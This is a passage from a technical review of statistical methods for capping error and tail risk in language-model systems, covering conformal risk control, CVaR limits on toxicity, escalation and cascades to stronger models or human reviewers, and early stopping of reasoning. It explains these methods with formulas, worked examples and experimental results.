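to the observed rate. With 300 questions and 90% confidence the margin is 6.2 percentage points, which leaves no room for even one wrong answer. Bates and colleagues present this version only as an illustration. When each loss is either 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial bound, and that would let 13 wrong answers pass.

The conformal method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, makes a smaller allowance. It treats the next question as if it were certain to bring the maximum loss, $B$, and picks the least strict threshold at which

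$$\frac{L_1+\dots+L_n+B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where the $L_i$ are the losses on the calibration questions and α is the limit. For wrong submissions $B$ is 1, so the number of wrong calibration answers that pass, plus one, must be at most 0.065 × 301 = 19.6. At most 18 may pass, and the expected wrong-submission rate is at most 19/301, or about 6.3%.

The proof starts with an imaginary operator who can see all 301 questions, including the next one, and chooses the least strict threshold that lets at most 19 wrong answers through. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the next question is equally likely to be any of the 301, so its chance of being one of those wrong answers is at most 19/301. The real operator's threshold is at least as strict, because it already counts the unseen question as a failure, so the same bound holds.

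"Expected" here means averaged over calibration sets as well as future questions, but an operator usually calibrates only once. If the questions are independent, no scores tie, and the model would exceed the limit by always answering, the binomial distribution gives a 42% chance that the threshold chosen in this example has a true rate above 6.5%. The overshoot is usually small, because the true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In Chen and Li's experiments, 28 of 36 test results were at or below their limits. They also split the Omni-MATH problems into calibration and test sets 2,000 times, and the average rate was 6.31%, almost exactly the theoretical figure.

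In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues choose a threshold through a series of statistical tests. Each test takes as its hypothesis that a candidate threshold's true risk exceeds the limit, and the operator may use that threshold only if the test rejects the hypothesis. Testing many candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One correction divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of candidates. Another tests them in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure, which allows every test to use the whole of δ.

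This method works for selective error because it doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, but it needs many answers. With ten candidate thresholds, a 10% limit on selective error and δ = 0.1, each test has to reach the 0.01 level. If the true error were 10%, the chance of no errors in $m$ answers would be $0.9^m$, which first drops below 0.01 at $m=44$. So the operator needs 44 accepted answers without a mistake. On Omni-MATH, Chen and Li certified a selective error limit in only 3 of 72 attempts with their preferred confidence score, each time for a limit of 30%.

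For a 6.5% limit on wrong submissions, 300 questions and, where it applies, 90% confidence, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Promise | Assumptions | Wrong calibration answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | With probability at least 90%, the chosen threshold's true rate is within the limit | Independent questions from the same source as future ones; a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter | 13 |
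| Conformal risk control | The rate is within the limit on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable questions; a bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter | 18 |
| Learn then Test | With probability at least 90%, every certified threshold is within the limit | Independent questions from the same source as future ones; a valid test for the chosen risk | 9 if ten thresholds share δ, 13 if tested in order |

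The high-probability guarantee seems better for a system that someone calibrates once and then leaves running. It reduces coverage somewhat, because letting fewer wrong answers through also means withholding some right answers with similar scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) provides this kind of guarantee for language models, using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers given.

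The requirement that losses never rise as the threshold gets stricter causes no problem for a system that either submits a finished answer or withholds it. It may fail for a system that responds to a stricter threshold by reasoning for longer, since a model can revise a right answer into a wrong one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control can then fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but the resulting threshold is useful only if the original losses were nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows more generally that monotone losses matter only because they make the procedure stable when one example is added or removed, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

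All of these methods also need future questions to resemble the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general bound in which the limit grows by $B$ times the sum of the calibration questions' total variation distances from the new question. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each of 300 calibration questions is at a distance of 0.001, the bound loosens by 30 percentage points. Chen and Li prove a far tighter bound for the case where calibration questions are drawn independently from one source and future questions from another. Their bound adds the distance between the two sources only once. The operator rarely knows that distance.

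A cap can also hold overall but fail for one kind of question. If three quarters of the questions are arithmetic, with 2% wrong submissions, and the rest are medical, with 20%, the overall rate is 6.5%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) therefore controls risk separately for each group, though each group then needs its own calibration questions.

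### Limiting the worst cases

These methods can count some mistakes as worse than others. Bates and colleagues illustrate their method with brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and the mildest mistake a loss of 0.1. The method then caps the average loss. But the average can be low even if a few cases go terribly, as long as nearly all the others go well.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For a loss $L$ and a worst fraction β, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, give a formula equivalent to

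$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\inf_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the loss at which the tail begins, and the second term is the average excess over it within the tail. Compare system A, which loses 1 in 10% of cases, with system B, which loses 10 in 1% of cases:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 95th percentile of loss | 1 | 0 |
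| Average over the worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

In the worst 5% of cases, A loses 1 every time. B loses 10 in a fifth of them and nothing in the rest, for an average of 2. B still looks better by the 95th percentile, and would even if its rare loss were 10,000. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), on problem-solving rules written by language models, prefers CVaR for this reason, since a percentile does not reflect how bad the losses beyond it are.

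CVaR adds no information beyond the error rate unless some mistakes are worse than others. If a system submits wrong answers to 3% of questions and each has a loss of 1, the average loss over the worst 5% of questions is 0.6, which is 3% divided by 5%. Once the error rate passes 5%, that average stays at 1 however many more mistakes the system makes.

Toxic output is one such case, because a few responses are vile even though most are harmless. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set limits on the CVaR of toxicity for Meta's Llama 2 7B. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and scored them with a deliberately biased toxicity classifier. The original, unbiased classifier stood in for human raters. They used 60% of the prompts to choose a cut-off for the biased score, based on a 95% upper confidence bound on CVaR.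 The system then resampled until a response scored below the cut-off. On the remaining prompts, tail toxicity stayed within every limit they tried, whether measured over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases. The system needed fewer samples when the two classifiers agreed more closely. Chen and colleagues also point out that a system could meet any limit by declining every prompt, so excessive abstention needs monitoring under a tail cap, as it does under an error cap.

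Defenders of expected utility reply that severe harms belong in the loss function. If a harm scored as 10 is more than ten times as bad as one scored as 1, it should get a higher score. With a score of 30, for example, the mean losses of A and B become 0.1 and 0.3, which ranks them correctly without a tail measure. CVaR also needs numerical losses, plus a choice of tail fraction that changes the answer, as the table shows. It also ignores everything outside the tail. A system that loses 1 in every case has a worst-5% average of 1, the same as A, which loses 1 in only a tenth of cases.

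This reply seems right where mistakes affect separate people or tasks, but it is harder to apply when losses accumulate. If thousands of users ask copies of one model the same question, a single flaw produces thousands of wrong answers at once, and the total may ruin a firm that could absorb any one of them. A loss function defined on one question at a time can't represent this. The consistent remedy is to define the loss over the total, but few operators could specify that function, and a limit on the tail of the total is a workable substitute. Since CVaR ignores ordinary cases, such a limit works better as a constraint added to expected loss than as a replacement for it.

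Tail risk is also hard to estimate because, as *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes, the events that determine CVaR are the rarest in the data. About one in twenty calibration sets of 300 would contain none of B's large losses and so give an estimated tail risk of zero. For workflows with several stages, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes allocating more test runs to the stages whose uncertainty most affects the final estimate.

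Conformal risk control can still guarantee a limit on CVaR. Angelopoulos and colleagues left this possibility open, and Yeh and colleagues proved it. If the operator fixes $t$ without looking at the calibration set, the expression inside the braces is an ordinary average of a transformed loss, so the conformal method applies to it. However, the guarantee needs a larger safety margin. For the worst 5%, the transformation multiplies the part of each loss above $t$ by 20, and the allowance for the unseen case grows with it. With 300 cases, a maximum loss of 10 and $t=0$, that allowance rises from 0.03 to 0.66. If the calibration set contained three of B's large losses, the method would certify a CVaR of at most about 2.7, when the true figure is 2.

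### Tail risk over several steps

CVaR raises a further difficulty when a controller makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the controller first checks a draft answer. In 95% of cases the check passes and there is no loss. In the other 5% it fails, and the controller can either submit the draft anyway, with a 20% chance that it is wrong and the loss is 10, or escalate to a person, which always incurs a loss of 3.

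Before the check, the controller compares two plans by their average loss over the worst 5% of cases. If it plans to submit after a failed check, it loses 10 in 1% of all cases, so the average is 2. If it plans to escalate instead, it loses 3 in 5% of all cases, so the average is 3. It therefore plans to submit.

Then the check fails, and the controller applies the same criterion to its new situation. In the worst 5% of the remaining possibilities, it always loses 10 if it submits and 3 if it escalates. So it escalates, abandoning its plan even though the plan already covered a failed check. By the original measure, this behavior gives a CVaR of 3 when it could have been 2.

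Expected loss doesn't have this problem. After a failed check, submitting has an average loss of 2 and escalating has a loss of 3, so submitting is better whether the controller works this out before the check or after it. An overall mean is a weighted average of the means in each branch, so the best choice in one branch does not depend on the others. With CVaR, the worst 5% of cases are first picked from all the branches. If the controller recomputes CVaR after a failed check, which happens 5% of the time, it counts only the worst 5% of that branch, or 0.25% of the original cases.

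One remedy is to settle the whole plan in advance and keep to it. To do this, the controller keeps the original $t$ from the formula, which is 0 here, and at each step minimises the expected excess of total loss above $t$. Because this objective is an expectation, the plan stays consistent, provided that the controller keeps track of the losses so far. Another remedy is to work backwards, applying CVaR at every step, so that the plan accounts for the controller's later caution. The controller would then plan to escalate from the start. Its behaviour is consistent, but it minimises a stricter quantity than the CVaR of the total loss, and it still ends up with 3.

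### Tail criteria in existing systems

Few systems of this kind use a tail criterion, and *R2V Agent* (2026) appears to be the only published controller that optimises one over losses. It trains a router to decide, at each step of a task, whether an agent run by a small model should call a stronger one. Its training includes a CVaR term to avoid routing policies that use little compute on average but fail catastrophically under the worst random disturbances. The tail therefore consists of the runs with the worst disturbances, which are not necessarily those where a mistake would do the most harm.

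Other uses of CVaR are further from the controller's decision. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the rewards used to train the model, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies it while a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, produces its output. Chen and Li's method, Tail-CRC, controls the ordinary wrong-submission rate. The "tail" in its name refers to the most surprising tokens in an answer, which serve as a confidence score. The stopping thresholds in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also cap an expected error rate.

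The label "risk-sensitive" can also describe a simpler objective, expected loss with an added penalty for one kind of mistake. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) uses it for a controller that decides whether a coding agent should use a retrieved memory. The core of the controller's score is the expected reward, minus a penalty times the probability that the memory is a false match, minus a cost.

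## When should a system hand a problem to a stronger model or a person?

When a system escalates a question instead of abstaining, the user still gets an answer. But using a stronger model or a person takes extra resources, and the helper may also be wrong, so the system has to weigh the helper's reliability against its own. Many systems make this decision either before the first model starts, by choosing a model for each question, or after it finishes, by scoring its answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out when a small model should hand over partway through its reasoning, and calls the method Bayesian Self-Escalation.

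### Finishing or handing over

Suppose the small model has completed step $t$ of $T$, and its finished answer will be right with probability $b$. Each step costs κ, escalating costs γ, a wrong final answer costs $L$, and the helper is right with probability $q$. Finishing the job locally then has an expected cost of $(T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$, and escalating has an expected cost of $\gamma+(1-q)L$. The computation already spent appears in neither. The system should escalate when

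$$b<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

Suppose a helper is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 1 for escalating, 10 for an error and 0.5 for the computation left. The expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 if the system escalates and $0.5 + 10(1 - b)$ if it finishes the answer itself, where $b$ is its chance of success. These are equal when $b$ is 0.85, so the system should escalate when $b$ is lower than that. Near the end of the answer, escalating saves almost no computation, and the threshold drops to 0.80.

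Raising the penalty for an error from 10 to 1,000 raises this threshold only from 0.85 to just under 0.90, because a system that is already 95% sure gains nothing from a helper who is right 90% of the time. But the threshold for answering rather than abstaining keeps rising towards 1 as the penalty grows. If the question is about a drug dose, a system that is 95% sure may therefore have good reason to abstain rather than answer or pass the question to that helper.

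### Waiting for more evidence

The formula compares escalating now with committing to finish the answer. It leaves out the option of writing a little more and then deciding whether to escalate.

Suppose $b$ is 0.8 in the example, so by the formula the system should escalate, at a cost of 2. Suppose also that halfway through the remaining computation, the working will look either promising, with probability ⅔, or muddled. Promising working raises the chance of success to 0.95, and the system then finishes at a further cost of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Muddled working lowers the chance to 0.5, and the system then escalates at a cost of 2. Including the 0.25 for the first half of the computation, the expected cost of waiting is 0.25 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 2, or about 1.42. This is less than the cost of escalating immediately, so the system should wait.

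Shaikh's dynamic programme includes this option. Let $V_t(b)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. At the last step the system either escalates or answers:

$$V_T(b)=\min\{\gamma+(1-q)L,\ (1-b)L\}.$$

At every earlier step it either escalates or pays for one more step and looks again:

$$V_t(b)=\min\{\gamma+(1-q)L,\ \kappa+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})\mid b_t=b]\}.$$

A computer solves this before the system goes into use, working backwards from the last step. The belief $b$ comes from signals that the small model produces as it writes, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. For each signal, the system divides how common the signal is in successful attempts by how common it is in failed ones, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds of success. Developers estimate these frequencies from attempts with known outcomes. The sum is exact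 only if the signals are independent given the outcome, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

Under that assumption, Shaikh proves that the best policy at every step is to escalate when $b$ is below a threshold and continue when it is above. The loss from escalating doesn't depend on $b$, but the expected loss from continuing falls as $b$ rises, because a higher belief now makes a higher belief later more likely.

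That value changes as the model writes because escalating earlier saves more computation but gives up more of the evidence still to come. In a simulation of 40 steps with a small penalty for each step (κ = 0.002, with γ = 0.15, $L$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.9), the threshold rose from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. With a penalty ten times as large, the threshold was about 1 for the first 20 steps, so the system would hand over every problem immediately.

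Like the one-step rule for valuing computations, this one-step formula can stop the work too early but not too late. The simulation shows how much this matters. The last column adds the cost of errors to the cost of computation and escalation:

| Policy | Accuracy | Computation and escalation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Helper only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
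| One-step formula | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish first, then escalate if doubtful | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Dynamic programme | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The one-step formula escalated 62% of problems after a single token. The dynamic programme did far better, but it hardly beat a constant threshold that Shaikh had tuned by trying different values. (Several policies beat the helper itself only because the simulated helper was equally reliable on every problem, however hard.)

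Shaikh's method is a version of a much older one, Abraham Wald's sequential test from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test takes one observation at a time and stops when the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses leaves a fixed interval. In Shaikh's version, the hypotheses are that the small model will succeed or that it will fail. It adds a deadline, unequal costs, and a likelihood ratio that developers have to estimate from data.

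### The cost of a wrong belief

If the system's belief is $\hat b$ when the true probability given the same signals is $b$, Shaikh shows that at the one-step threshold the excess cost is at most

$$L\cdot\mathbb{E}\,|b-\hat b|.$$

In the running example, suppose the system estimates its chance of success at 0.90 when it is really 0.75. It finishes the job at an expected cost of 3, when escalating would have cost 2. The excess cost of 1 is within the bound of 1.5. At any other threshold the bound needs an extra term, because even a tiny error in the estimate can then lead to a wrong choice with a large excess cost.

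Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated decision rule. The bound doesn't establish that, because it compares two systems that use the same threshold. In the simulation, the one-step formula did nearly 30% worse than the dynamic programme even though the beliefs were exactly right. The bound also takes the signals as given, so a system can satisfy it perfectly even if its signals are uninformative.

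Confident mistakes are damaging, though. Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts in the simulation produce the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help than before.

### A trial on programming tasks

Shaikh published three predictions before testing real models. Escalating partway through an answer should give better accuracy than existing methods at the same cost. The system's belief should separate successes from failures more accurately as the answer progresses. The method's advantage should shrink as calibration gets worse.

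The experiment used two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks with automatic tests. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The system estimated its chance of success from running averages of three measures of the small model's token probabilities.

The first two predictions held, and Shaikh didn't test the third. To reach about 75% accuracy, the system generated 14,841 tokens, compared with 21,273 when the small model always finished before the decision. At that accuracy, it escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Deciding earlier saves more computation, but the belief is less reliable then. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over the course of the answer.

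This is a modest test. The first prediction also covered routers that choose a model in advance, but the experiment didn't include one. Counting tokens understates how much computation escalation uses, since a token from the larger model takes more than four times as much as one from the smaller model. Most importantly, the system used only a constant threshold, so nobody has yet tried the dynamic programme on a real model. The method also wouldn't work with many commercial services, because they don't release token probabilities while the model is writing.

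The results also suggest that $q$ may not be constant. Shaikh's figures imply that the large model solved 154 of the 160 tasks that the small one had solved, but only 54 of the 97 that it had failed. Escalation helps only if the small model would be wrong and the helper right, and it does harm if the reverse is true. A low chance of success for the small model is therefore not enough to justify the fee, because the problem may be too hard for the helper as well.

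### Giving up early

If only the last and most expensive model in a cascade can abstain, some questions will incur the cost of every model and still go unanswered. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the earlier models abstain too.

Each model before the last has two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, a model answers if its confidence is above 0.8, passes the question on if its confidence is between 0.3 and 0.8, and abstains for the whole cascade below 0.3. This saves money if the small model's very low confidence is a good sign that the large model would abstain as well. Zellinger and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimise

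$$P(\text{wrong answer given})+\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]+\lambda_a\,P(\text{abstain}),$$

for a range of prices on computation ($\lambda_c$) and abstention ($\lambda_a$).

In tests of 16 pairs of models, early abstention lowered the loss by 2.2% on average compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics, medical exams, general knowledge, trivia, common misconceptions and news summaries. Cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the share of questions left unanswered rose by 4.1 percentage points. The benefit was largest where computation was expensive and the penalty for abstaining was small.

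The average error rate fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.0%. If that is a share of all questions, as it is in the loss, then for every 1,000 questions the cascade left about 41 more unanswered, of which about 34 would have been answered correctly and only 7 incorrectly. Early abstention mainly saves money, and it suits operators who don't much mind unanswered questions.

Early abstention also did worse in 25 of the 96 combinations of benchmark and model pair. On the trivia questions it raised the average loss by 2.0%, and by 16.9% when GPT-4o mini passed questions to GPT-4o. On school mathematics, one pair of Qwen models did 11.8% worse with it. In principle early abstention can never hurt, since a threshold of zero switches it off. The likely cause is the fitting, because Zellinger and colleagues set each cascade's thresholds from about 300 examples, and early abstention adds another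 threshold.

### How many models does a cascade need?

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, asks whether longer cascades are better, given a fixed budget. The best thresholds satisfy a simple condition. Take a question exactly at threshold $i$, where the cascade could equally well answer or pass it on. Then for every threshold,

$$\frac{\text{expected gain in accuracy from passing the question on}}{\text{expected cost of passing it on}}=\lambda.$$

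If escalating borderline questions gained more accuracy per dollar at one threshold than at another, the operator could get more right answers for the same money by escalating slightly more at the first and slightly less at the second. Shaikh's formula has the same form, setting $(q-b)/\gamma$ equal to $1/L$ at the last step. An operator who fixes a budget therefore also implicitly sets a price on errors.

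Bouchard tested every cascade of up to five models from a pool of eight, on five benchmarks and with nine kinds of confidence score. Bouchard used half of the questions to choose the models and thresholds, and the other half to test them. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. In the worst case, allowing five models lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Longer cascades can more easily overfit the questions used to choose them, but overfitting doesn't fully explain these results. Even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, which hides any overfitting, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

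The quality of the confidence scores mattered more. The first model's real scores predicted whether its own answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80. When Bouchard replaced them with simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. But the gains disappeared when the simulated scores partly reflected how hard each question was for all the models, even with the same AUROC. A system using such scores escalates many questions that the next model also gets wrong.

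For two models, Bouchard proves that the advantage of escalating by confidence over escalating at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\big(A_1-\tfrac12\big)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big(A_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two models' accuracies, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the AUROCs of the first model's score for predicting the first and second models' correctness. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, the second is right 80% of the time, and $A_1$ is 0.9. If the score barely predicts the second model's correctness, with $A_2$ at 0.6, the advantage is 8 percentage points. If it predicts both models' correctness equally well, with $A_2$ also at 0.9, the advantage is 3.2 points.

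A score that tracks how hard a problem is for all the models is therefore well suited to early abstention but poor for deciding what to escalate. An operator with such scores may gain more by letting a two-model cascade abstain early than by adding a third model. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, because Bouchard's cascades always had to answer. Both sets also used models well behind today's best, and a pool of models with different strengths could behave differently.

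### People as the last tier

When the helper is a person, researchers call the problem learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Madras and co-authors (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who jointly trained a predictor and a rule for deferring to an expert. The aim is to make the combination as accurate as possible, so the rule must account for the expert's strengths as well as the model's weaknesses. If a model is right on 60% of each of two kinds of scan, and a radiologist is right on 95% of one kind and 50% of the other, only the first kind should go to the radiologist. Later methods keep the model fixed and learn only the deferral rule, which is more practical with a large language model.

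*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that can pass a question from a small language model to a larger one or to a person. An earlier version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The system asks a model whether the proposed answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as a raw score. A small statistical model, fitted to 100 examples, converts this score into the probability that the answer is right and estimates how uncertain that probability is. If the probability is too low for the small model's answer, the system sends the question to the large model. If the uncertainty is too high at either stage, it sends the question to the person and uses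 their answer to adjust its thresholds.

Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower combined cost of errors, computation and human help than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams. It showed no clear gain on MedQA, from American medical board exams. Fanconi and van der Schaar suggest that poor confidence estimates caused this. Checks by the larger model had made escalation much more cost-effective on the science questions, but brought no reliable benefit on either medical set. The method's weakest results were therefore in medicine, where an operator would most want a person to catch mistakes. The rule for involving a person also has a gap, because it depends on how uncertain the probability estimate is. The large model could give an answer with only an estimated 40% chance of being right, as long as that estimate was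 fairly certain.

The experiment treats the person's answer as correct and sets the penalty for asking at a tenth of the penalty for an error. Under those assumptions, Shaikh's formula with no computation left gives a confidence threshold of 0.90, below which the system should escalate. If the person is right only 85% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.75. A system designed for a perfect reviewer would then escalate every question with confidence between 0.75 and 0.90, even though answering would have a lower expected penalty.

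### Reviewers are busy and make mistakes

A reviewer's time is also limited, and every case sent for review delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues model this with a queue. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

$$1-\frac{M_t(n)}{c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of an error and $M_t(n)$ is the full cost of sending one more case at time $t$ to a queue of $n$. That includes the reviewer's fee and the extra waiting, for this case and for later ones. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1, each minute of waiting costs 0.1, and a review takes two minutes. If no other cases arrive, the threshold is 0.88 with an empty queue but 0.70 with nine cases waiting. The same answer might go to a person at nine in the morning and straight to the user at noon.

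The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, but it finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the case. If early luck makes its estimate for one level too high, it stops deferring those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start with a low estimate of the model's accuracy and raise it as reviews come back. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, and they too assumed that reviewers are always right. On the medical questions, it was essential to account for the queue whenever reviewers couldn't finish each case before the next arrived.

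*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops the assumption that an expert's reliability stays constant. Its simulated experts improve with practice at first and then get worse as they tire, so each case the system defers changes how reliable the expert will be on the next one.

Good confidence scores can reduce the need for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The paper also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem, so they missed hidden defects while feeling confident. A controller should therefore estimate $q$ from reviewers' measured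 results rather than their confidence.

The best evidence from real work comes from a randomised experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. About half of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard requests, and took over when an algorithm raised an alarm or when they saw fit. The others handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues then matched each chat that the agent had started with a similar one handled entirely by a person:

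| How the chat went | Chats | Length | Customers who came back about the same issue | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm: customer frustrated | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

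Human workers could rescue a chat when the agent had reached its technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. Alarms about frustration tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of putting things right.

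Part of this gap may come from how the groups were compared. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, but not the type of alarm. Customers were in the frustrated group because their chats had gone badly, while the customers they were matched with had not been selected that way. Ratings also fell nearly as much when the agent finished alone, so some customers may have disliked talking to it. The rise in repeat contacts is stronger evidence that late takeovers failed. The arrangement did free up the supervising workers' attention for other chats. In chats that the agent never touched, they were slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

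Shaikh's dynamic programme treats the helper as equally reliable at every step, so if late takeovers do work less well, it leaves out a drawback of waiting for more evidence. In the earlier example, waiting reduced the expected loss from 2 to 1.42. If the delay cut the helper's reliability from 0.9 to 0.7, the expected loss from escalating after a muddled start would be 4 instead of 2. The overall expected loss from waiting would then be about 2.08, so the system should hand over at once.

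## Can reasoning be stopped early while errors stay under a set limit?

A system can save computation without any helper by stopping when further reasoning is unlikely to change its answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B this problem: the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, so how old will Allen be in ten years? The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Asked for an answer at seven points along the way, it gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The right answer is 109 (99 is Allen's age today). The model had it after 512 tokens and used the rest to confirm it, but stopping at 256 tokens would have given 112.

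Many systems stop reasoning when a confidence score passes a threshold. The best threshold is hard to guess because it depends on the score, the model and the kind of problem. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang et al.) lets the operator choose an acceptable error rate instead, and uses a calibration set to find thresholds that meet it.

### An upper and a lower threshold

Conformal Thinking splits the reasoning into chunks at blank lines. After each chunk it adds a phrase that makes the model state a final answer, and computes a confidence score. One such score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another is the entropy of the next token, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. A probe on the model's activations also works, as does a plain count of the tokens so far. The system smooths the score $s_t$ to reduce noise, and stops at the first chunk $t$ where

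$$s_t\ge\lambda_+\quad\text{or}\quad s_t\le\lambda_-(t).$$

The system gives its current answer above the upper threshold $\lambda_+$, where that answer looks right, and abstains below the lower threshold $\lambda_-(t)$, where the problem looks hopeless. If neither happens, it reasons until its budget of $T$ chunks runs out.

The lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the reasoning goes on, so the model's confidence has to keep growing for the reasoning to continue. A constant threshold would stop the reasoning only when confidence drops, but a stuck model may stay at the same middling confidence for thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues scale the curve so that it never crosses the upper threshold.

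Here are two invented problems, with a budget of ten chunks and an upper threshold of 0.85:

| Chunk | Lower threshold | Solvable problem: confidence | Its current answer | Unsolvable problem: confidence | Its current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.25 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Wrong | 0.35 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Wrong | 0.20 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Right | 0.40 | Wrong |
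| 5 | 0.34 | 0.78 | Right | 0.30 (abstains) | Wrong |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.90 (answers) | Right | | |

On the solvable problem, confidence exceeds 0.85 at the sixth chunk and the system answers correctly, saving four chunks. On the unsolvable one, confidence fluctuates. It is higher at the fifth chunk than at the third, but the lower threshold has risen above it, so the system gives up, saving five chunks.

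### Four losses

Let $f_t$ be the model's answer after chunk $t$, and $y^*$ the correct answer. The loss for the upper threshold is 1 if the system stops there with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise:

$$\ell^+=\mathbf 1[s_t\ge\lambda_+]\;\mathbf 1[f_t\ne y^*].$$

The loss for the lower threshold depends on what would have happened next. It is the share of the remaining chunks, including the present one, at which the model's answer would have been right:

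$$\ell^-=\frac{\mathbf 1[s_t\le\lambda_-(t)]}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbf 1[f_k=y^*].$$

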